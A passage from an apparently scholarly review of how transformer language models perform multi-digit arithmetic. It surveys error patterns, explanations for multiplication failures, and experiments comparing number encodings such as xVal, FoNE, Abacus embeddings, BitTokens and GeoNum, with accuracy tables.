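Other studies have also found that the first and last digits of the answer are the easiest. In *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026), small transformers that multiplied by a single digit learned these digits fastest. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) also multiplied by a single digit, but used numbers of up to 40 digits. Its models learned the answer from the leading digits downwards, and learned the units digit quickly in parallel. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) describes middle digits as a particular weakness of language models.

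A model that took the leading digits from an approximate magnitude and the last digits from exact remainders would show this pattern. *Close enough?* offers some evidence on this from five small models, which had to answer 16,991 problems immediately. The problems ranged from multiplying two one-digit numbers to multiplying a three-digit number by a four-digit one.

| Model | Correct answers | Wrong tens digits that were still correctly odd or even |
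|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 60.8% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 56.4% | 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | 50.4% | 67.9% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 28.8% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25.0% | 45.2% |

When Qwen3.5 2B got the tens digit wrong, which happened 3,542 times, the wrong digit had the same parity as the correct one far more often than the roughly 44% expected by chance. For 36 × 59, which is 2124, it would be more likely to write 2144 or 2164 than 2134. If the units digit is right, such answers are off by a multiple of 20, so they have the same position as the correct answer on every circle whose period divides 20.

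The same model's wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. In the two highest columns, 64% and 85% of wrong digits were off by one, as would happen if the model made a rough estimate of the answer's size that was slightly too high or too low. But a small relative error doesn't require a magnitude code. If only the tens digit of 2124 is wrong, the answer can be off by at most 70, or 3.3%, however the model represents numbers.

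These results fit an approximate magnitude combined with partial information about remainders, but they don't show that the final digits are exact. Qwen3.5 2B also got units digits wrong, and those errors had the correct parity 89.8% of the time, only modestly above the 79.1% expected from its preference for even digits. The parity pattern was absent in Llama and Gemma, though both models may have been too inaccurate to show it. Llama reads three-digit tokens, but putting spaces between the digits didn't produce the pattern. Nobody intervened on the models' activations, so the link to circular codes is inferred from the errors.

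An earlier paper, *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo, 2024), also found that models often missed the last digit of a long product, which depends only on the last digits of the two numbers being multiplied. The same models often predicted the first digit correctly and confidently without written steps, although it depends on all the digits of both numbers.

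Wen and colleagues' explanation of addition errors did not extend to multiplication. They had found that errors in addition cluster where the amount to carry is close to a whole number. For products of two-digit numbers in Qwen3.5 2B, their curve had an R² of −1.74, which means it predicted the error rate worse than using the average every time. Problems without carries were easier, but the model can also get partial products wrong before adding them.

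Juan and colleagues found more direct evidence for a rough estimate in Gemma 4 12B, using products of a two-digit and a one-digit number. In layers where a probe could not yet identify the exact product, another probe could already estimate its size from slow waves. The exact product became much easier to read around layer 35 of 48. They also tested the running total from Bai and colleagues' analysis. Swapping the higher column's total between problems controlled that total almost perfectly in some layers, but changed the complete answer much less reliably. Gemma therefore seems to compute the running total without relying on it alone.

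### A poor code, missing connections or too few steps

Researchers have proposed three explanations for why transformers fail to multiply long numbers. The network may represent digits in a form that doesn't suit multiplication, it may never learn to connect each answer digit with all the input digits it depends on, or it may have too few layers to finish the calculation in one pass.

The results of Bai and colleagues are strong evidence that a lack of layers doesn't explain why transformers fail to multiply four-digit numbers, since a two-layer network succeeded with the right training and a twelve-layer network failed without it. The successful training supervised the running total, which a network can compute only if it has made the right connections, but didn't specify how to arrange the digits. The prism is therefore as likely to be a result of successful learning as a cause of it.

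Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, found an even simpler fix, which was to put a space between digits. They trained six-layer transformers on a million products of four-digit numbers, written with the highest digit first. Without the spaces, the network solved 1% of new problems, while three runs with them solved 89%, 80% and 78%.

Spaces move the digits further apart, so distance in the text can't be what makes the connections hard to learn. Spaces also don't lengthen the calculation. Information still passes through only six layers before each digit, and a written space contains no information about the intermediate results. Satariyan and colleagues suggest that the space helps by giving each answer digit a position used only for that digit. Without it, the same vector has to represent the digit just written and predict the next one. They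 have not tested whether spaces in the answer alone would be enough, and they ran the version without spaces only once.

At these positions, the network represented the carry on a ring, with an angle that increased as the carry went from 0 to 30. To test this by patching, the researchers took pairs of problems with the same sum of partial products in a column but different carries, and copied the vector at the space before that column's digit from one problem to the other. For the thousands column, the digit changed as the new carry required in 95% to 100% of cases, averaged over two runs. The result was less clear in the next three columns, where some of the information was still at the neighbouring space. Because the sums in each pair matched, the vector might hold the running total instead of the carry alone.

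The ring shows that a continuous circular code can represent intermediate results as well as written numbers. Most of the remaining errors were off by one in the two middle digits, which a slightly wrong angle would explain.

Wei (2026) argues in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* that multiplication does not need long-range connections. If the partial products of two binary numbers are laid out on a grid, each step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells. A network with 321 parameters learned the rule for one step from numbers of up to six bits. Applied repeatedly, the network gave exact products for all tested pairs of numbers of up to 4,096 bits.

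This demonstration changes all three suspected causes at once, so their effects can't be separated. The grid supplies every partial product in the right place. The network can run for as many steps as the multiplication requires, about two more than the number of bits in each factor. It also receives each cell's value v as a magnitude and cos(πv) as a circular code with period T = 2, and it rounds to whole numbers after every step. Transformers given the same grid learned the single step perfectly, but failed when they had to repeat it on grids larger than those in training.

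Wei's result shows why the number of steps must eventually matter. The steps grow with the length of the numbers, while a transformer has a fixed number of layers. At a fixed length, though, changes to training can greatly improve accuracy. Wei cites earlier work in which changes such as reversing the answer and balancing the examples raised accuracy on five-digit products from 0% to 99.9%.

The six-layer network of Satariyan and colleagues usually computed and added sixteen partial products without writing any of them down. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) therefore makes too strong a claim when it concludes that six layers are too few to add six partial products at once. Its six-layer model wrote out all six partial products of 983 × 43 correctly, but gave their sum as 43992 instead of 42269.

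The explanation based on a poor code remains the least tested, because none of these experiments changes only the representation of the digits.

### With and without written steps

Satariyan and colleagues again provide the clearest comparison. Their network reached at most 89% accuracy when it had to answer immediately, but 100% within 13,000 training steps when it could write out its working first.

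For large commercial models, the evidence is less controlled. Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, measured difficulty by multiplying the total number of digits in a problem by the number of digits that are not zero. Two four-digit numbers without zeros have 8 × 8 = 64. They then fitted a curve to each model's accuracy. These are the values that the curves give for numbers without zeros, typed as digits:

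| Model | 3 × 3 digits | 4 × 4 digits | 5 × 5 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 18% | 0.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 21% | 0.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 98% | 67% | 3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99% | 68% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 97% | 72% | 8% |

The curves are rough summaries, but the drop is steep in every model. Misreading the numbers is not the cause. Balter and colleagues found that the models read the same numbers correctly from text, images or audio more than 99% of the time.

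Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes in this range and began to fail when both numbers had about ten digits. It also produced at least ten times as many output tokens as the other models, which suggests it wrote out much more working. The study did not run the same model with and without the extra tokens, so part of the difference in accuracy may come from the model itself.

Newer models do better still. *LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025) informally tested models on seven multiplications, five times each. In May 2025, no model solved the hardest, which used nine-digit numbers. In a June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each got all 35 answers right. The test doesn't separate immediate answers from those with written working.

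Large models can also do better with extra tokens that contain no working. In December 2025, *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reported that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of a set of fairly easy competition problems when it had to answer immediately, and 51% when a string of irrelevant numbers came before the answer. These were not multiplication problems, but the numbers may help for the same reason as the spaces in the small network, by adding positions where the model can calculate.

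## Whether giving models a better number code improves their arithmetic

Some researchers have designed number codes by hand, using vectors computed from a formula to replace or supplement the ones a model would normally learn. Most of them wanted to make models more accurate, but their results are also evidence about whether a poor code limits a model's arithmetic. If it does, a better code should raise accuracy.

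The simplest change is to group digits into tokens differently. Singh and Strouse added commas to numbers to force grouping from the right. This made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 much more accurate on long sums without changing the models' weights, so the usual grouping from the left had caused many of their errors. But commas do not change the learned vectors for tokens such as 473 and 736.

### The number 36 in four designed codes

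The purest magnitude code comes from Golkar, Pettee and colleagues (2023), in *xVal*. Their method puts the same placeholder token in the text for every number and multiplies that token's learned vector u by the value:

x(n) = n · u

A separate output then gives each answer as a single number, and training moves that number towards the correct value. The rescaling before each layer would make very large values hard to tell apart, so the data have to be scaled to fit between about −5 and 5. For example, 36 might be entered as 0.36.

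FoNE is a circular code from the same group as Zhou and colleagues' work on waves in GPT-2 XL. It also uses one token per number, and adds to that token's vector the coordinates

cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T) for T = 10, 100, 1000 and so on

with shorter periods for the digits after the decimal point. On the first two circles, 36 sits at 216° and 129.6°. To write an answer, the model produces a point for each digit, and the decoder picks the digit from 0 to 9 whose position matches best.

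Abacus embeddings, which McLeish and colleagues introduced in 2024, keep one token per digit and add a vector for the digit's place. In 36, the 6 becomes e(6) + p(units) and the 3 becomes e(3) + p(tens). The code for each digit stays the same, but the model no longer has to work out which digits of two numbers belong in the same column.

BitTokens, from Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings*, copy the format in which computers store decimals:

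n = (−1)^s × (1 + fraction) × 2^(E − 1023)

The number 36 equals 1.125 × 2⁵, so its sign s is 0, its exponent E is 1028 and its fraction is 0.125. In binary, these take 64 bits. Each bit becomes one entry in the vector, +1 for a 1 and −1 for a 0, and the bits of 1/36 follow in the same form. The model outputs a probability for each bit of the answer.

| Code | 36 as input | Output |
|---|---|---|
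| xVal | One direction, scaled by 36 | A single value |
| FoNE | 216° for T = 10, 129.6° for T = 100, and so on | A point on a circle for each digit |
| Abacus | 3 marked as tens, 6 marked as units | Ordinary digit tokens |
| BitTokens | Sign 0, exponent 10000000100, fraction 001000… | A probability for each bit |

BitTokens consist of separate units, but each unit stands for a binary digit rather than a number, so neighbouring numbers can have very different codes. For example, 31 and 32 differ in seven of the first 64 bits, while 32 and 33 differ in one.

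### Five codes in one small model

Kreitner and colleagues trained the same 117-million-parameter model separately with each of five number codes: xVal, FoNE, BitTokens, single-digit tokens and tokens of up to three digits. The training combined number comparison and calculation with ordinary web text. The numbers ranged in size from 10⁻¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ and had up to 15 significant digits, and the models had to answer immediately. The table shows how often each model's answers were exactly right.

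| Code | Addition and subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit tokens | 92.6% | 29.0% | 37.9% |
| Single-digit tokens | 96.2% | 78.4% | 51.4% |
| xVal | 0.2% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| FoNE | 76.7% | 16.4% | 13.6% |
| BitTokens | 97.7% | 97.8% | 98.2% |

The code clearly matters, but a circular code did worse than ordinary digits even at addition, the operation it suits best. xVal's failure is less surprising, because Kreitner and colleagues had to compress the values logarithmically to fit such a wide range between −5 and 5, and this left far too little precision for 15 digits.

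These codes also differ in how the model writes its answers, and Baeumel and colleagues found that the answer's format can matter more than the input's. One task helps to separate the two because the model answers with a letter for the interval that contains a number, and never has to write a number. FoNE reached 99.7% on this task, but only 85.9% when the model had to pick out and write the largest or smallest number in a list. Its inputs were evidently good enough for comparison, and writing the number probably caused many of the errors. xVal reached only 32.4% on the interval task, where guessing would give about 24%, so its inputs were already too coarse.

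BitTokens' success also depends on how the models were trained. Kreitner and colleagues trained them on easier multiplications and divisions first, and scored answers roughly by the share of the 15 significant digits that were right before the first error. With this ordering, BitTokens scored 0.99 in multiplication and single digits scored 0.89. Without it, single digits did better, scoring 0.48 to BitTokens' 0.39. BitTokens were also trained on different problems, which varied in their number of binary digits, while the problems for the other codes varied in their number of decimal digits.

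The choice of base also matters. A decimal version of BitTokens scored only 0.53 in multiplication, compared with 0.30 for FoNE, so much of BitTokens' advantage over FoNE may come from using binary digits rather than from using separate units instead of circles. BitTokens also make division easier by supplying a number's reciprocal with the input, which lets the model divide by 36 by multiplying by 1/36. When Kreitner and colleagues trained a model on division alone, leaving out the reciprocal lowered its score from 0.995 to 0.351.

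They also explain why FoNE struggles with multiplication. To add two numbers on a circle, a network needs only their positions on that circle. Multiplication can require more information. For example, 3 and 13 share a position on the circle with T = 10, but 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 and 13 × 0.5 = 6.5 do not, so the network has to use other circles to place the product on this one. Kreitner and colleagues argue that it must recover the digits, multiply them, carry and then convert the result back into angles. The last digit of a product of whole numbers is an exception, because it depends only on the last digits of the numbers being multiplied. Putting logarithms on the circles makes multiplication easy, but addition then no longer follows a simple rule. Kreitner and colleagues tried and failed to build a model that could switch between the two versions.

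### When an estimate is enough

Magnitude codes do better on data where a small error is acceptable. Golkar and colleagues compared xVal with four ways of writing numbers as tokens, all rounded to three digits. One of them gave every possible number its own token, 28,800 in all, making it a strict unit code. The models learned to forecast temperatures at weather stations. The average squared error was 0.0043 for xVal and 0.0045 for the unit code, a difference no larger than xVal's variation between runs. Codes that used two or three tokens per number had errors of about 0.052. Using one token per number therefore mattered far more than using a continuous code. One possible reason is that splitting the numbers made each example several times longer.

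A second task separated continuous from discrete codes more clearly. The models had to infer the size of the first planet's orbit from simulated planetary orbits. In the training data, this size was either exactly 1 or more than 1.16. When the true value fell between 1 and 1.16, xVal's squared error was 0.00016, against 0.0041 for the best token code. With most of the token codes, the models predicted only sizes that had appeared in training. For values seen in training, the two best token codes were more accurate, with an error of 0.000004 against 0.000051 for xVal. A continuous code helps a model interpolate between values seen in training, but is less accurate than a discrete code at reproducing those values.

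Models couldn't infer the planet's mass with any of the codes, and they did worst with xVal. Golkar and colleagues suspect this is because xVal outputs a single value, which can't express that several masses are plausible. But models did almost as badly with the unit code, whose output could express this.

Medical records contain both precise values and a lot of noise. In *How Should Transformers Encode Numeric Values in Electronic Health Records?*, Montgomery, Igel and colleagues (2026) compared five number codes in a six-layer transformer they trained on Danish hospital records.

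| Method | How the value of a blood test enters the model |
|---|---|
| Discrete | Sort the value into a bin, which has its own token |
| Combination | Turn the exact value into a vector with a linear layer and insert it as a token |
| Combined binning | Sort the value into a bin first, then use the same linear layer |
| Concatenation | Join the vectors for the value and the name of the test |
| FiLM | Let the name of the test set how the value is scaled and shifted |

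FiLM (feature-wise linear modulation) computes

e = γ(c) · v + β(c)

where v is the vector for the value, c is the vector for the name of the test, and γ and β are functions that the model learns. The number 36 can therefore have a different vector as a temperature than as a protein level.

Montgomery and colleagues tested arithmetic by inserting invented test results into 100,000 real patient histories. The model had to predict whether the sum, product or some other function of these results was above the median for all patients. FiLM was best at sums, products and polynomials, especially with few values and little noise. Its lead in multiplication was mostly significant with up to 64 values, but less consistent beyond that. The combination method, which also keeps exact values, fell between FiLM and the methods that use bins. This suggests that both the exact value and its link to a particular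 test help.

Bins had an advantage when data were scarce and the signal was weak. The best number of bins B grew slowly with the number of values N:

B = 1.14 × N^0.237

For 100,000 values, the formula gives only about 17 bins. The exponent could lie anywhere from 0.09 to 0.39, but the formula suggests that discarding precision can make learning more stable. When the models predicted real cases of breast cancer, lung cancer and stroke, laboratory values improved the predictions only modestly, and no number code was consistently best.

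This is the most careful comparison of discrete and continuous inputs so far, but it provides little evidence about exact arithmetic. A rough estimate is usually enough to tell whether a product exceeds the median, so the task favours a magnitude code. Montgomery and colleagues also note that the methods differ in both the code and the surrounding architecture. The cleanest comparison is between combination and combined binning, which differ mainly in whether the value goes into a bin first.

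### Adding a code to a model that already has one

A pre-trained model has already adapted to its own number vectors during training on a large amount of text. The survey *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) concludes that changes that help models trained from scratch, such as Abacus embeddings and reversed digits, often can't be applied to pre-trained models.

In *GeoNum*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested several number codes in pre-trained Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. Their own code, also called GeoNum, gives the model a magnitude for each digit before the decimal point. Each magnitude includes that digit and all the digits to its right, so 3456.78 becomes 3.45678, 4.5678, 5.678 and 6.78. The code also gives the part after the decimal point a position on a circle. The table shows how many of the 3-billion-parameter model's answers were within 0.1% of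 the correct value on three sets of problems with decimals.

| Code | NumericBench | NUPA | FERMAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tokens, no extra training | 35% | 23% | 21% |
| Ordinary tokens, fine-tuned | 62% | 35% | 39% |
| xVal | 45% | 25% | 19% |
| FoNE | 59% | 32% | 15% |
| GeoNum | 71% | 52% | 45% |

Fine-tuning with ordinary tokens beat both xVal and FoNE on every set, and did the same in the smaller model apart from one tie with FoNE. A mathematically tidier code can therefore work less well than the one a model already has. GeoNum improved on plain fine-tuning, but the researchers trained its encoder separately on numbers before connecting it to Llama, so the extra training may explain part of the gain.

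The experiment by Zhou and colleagues, described earlier, comes closest to testing the vectors alone. They gave pre-trained number embeddings to GPT-2 small, keeping the architecture and the sums the same, and it learned short sums perfectly. However, GPT-2 uses the same vectors to read tokens and to score possible answers, so the swap may have improved the output as well as the input.

### Numbers longer than those in training

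Better scores on familiar lengths could come from a general method of addition or from one that works only within the trained range. In October 2026, Barman and colleagues tested this with an encoder that combines circles with a logarithmic magnitude:

num(x) = W · φ(x) + g(log₁₀(|x| + 1)) + e_sign

Here φ(x) lists the sines and cosines of x for periods that are powers of ten, W is a learned matrix, g is a small network, and e_sign is a vector for plus or minus. The result resembles the helix in GPT-J, but its line is logarithmic rather than evenly spaced. They fine-tuned several small pre-trained models on addition, with and without this encoder, and then gave them longer numbers.

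| Model (longest numbers in training) | Input | Trained lengths | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (6 digits) | Text | 30.2% | 0% | 0% |
| | Encoder | 99.5% | 58.3% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B (15 digits) | Text | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| | Encoder | 97.7% | 26.7% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3 0.6B (20 digits) | Text | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| | Encoder | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |
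| | Abacus-style places | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |
| Lucie 7B (30 digits) | Text | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| | Encoder | 99.1% | 33.6% | 8.2% |

The encoder helped every model at the trained lengths and slightly beyond them, but most of the gain disappeared when the numbers were a few digits longer. In Qwen3 0.6B, marking each digit's place scored lower than the encoder at familiar lengths but was more than three times as accurate on the longest numbers. The place markers show only which digits belong together, not how to add or carry, yet they seem to have helped the model learn a general procedure more than a richer description of each number's value did. The result also shows that a pre-trained model can sometimes benefit from such a change, despite Ni's general conclusion.

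Barman and colleagues also checked whether the encoder had improved the internal code. They trained probes to read the last digit of the sum from Llama 3.2 1B's vector just before the answer. Accuracy was 12.7% with text alone, barely above chance, and 84.8% with the encoder. But the model with the encoder still failed on numbers three or four digits longer than those in training, so making the last digit easier to read from the vector was not enough to produce a general method. It was also unnecessary for good scores within the training range, where the text-only model got 94.4% of the sums right.

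The gains overstate what the encoder could do alone, because the models were changed in other ways too. GPT-2 small also received a special decoder that had access to the digits of both numbers, lined up in columns, and wrote the answer starting with the units digit. The larger models kept their usual output but had extra training on carries and answer lengths.

Its failures are not a clean test of circular codes either. By default, the longest period was 10¹², but Llama, Qwen and Lucie all trained on larger numbers and had to rely on the ordinary text tokens for the remaining digits. GPT-2 small, however, failed almost completely at nine and ten digits even though its numbers stayed within the limit.

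### Ordinary text, written steps and calculators

Most of these gains were measured on artificial problems. Kreitner and colleagues also trained their small model on ordinary text, and BitTokens did not make it worse at predicting that text. But they did not test whether the code helps with word problems or with recalling numerical facts. A code based on value also discards how a number was written, so 36 and 36.0 receive the same vector. That would be a drawback for dates, prices and version numbers, where the format carries meaning.

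A one-token code also removes the extra forward passes a model gets when it writes an answer in several tokens, which let it calculate a little more before each new piece. When Kreitner and colleagues trained models only to average short lists of numbers, those using BitTokens scored 0.53, while those using single-digit or three-digit tokens scored above 0.96.

Models that reason in text before answering can use many more passes. On the same kind of multiplication problems, GPT-5, released in August 2025 and now superseded, gave the exact answer 14.2% of the time with minimal reasoning, using 21 tokens on average, and 97.8% of the time with maximal reasoning, using 8,749. Kreitner and colleagues told the commercial models not to use calculators but could not check whether they complied. The small BitTokens model also reached 97.8%, with about two tokens per answer, after training on a set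 of 30 million multiplication problems. For a model that can reason at length, the main benefit of a better code may therefore be that it needs fewer tokens. A model with a calculator would benefit even less, since ordinary tokens are enough for copying digits.

Written steps don't always replace the internal calculation, though. Barman and colleagues gave Qwen3 32B an exact rule for adding column by column and asked it to record every step, with its usual reasoning mode off. On 35-digit numbers it got 39% of the sums right, compared with 26% when it answered directly and 14% when it devised its own steps. The carries it recorded were correct only about half the time, no better than always writing the same digit. Across all lengths, only 28 of its 594 correct answers matched the total its written steps led to. It must have reached most of the others another way, probably by adding the numbers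 internally.
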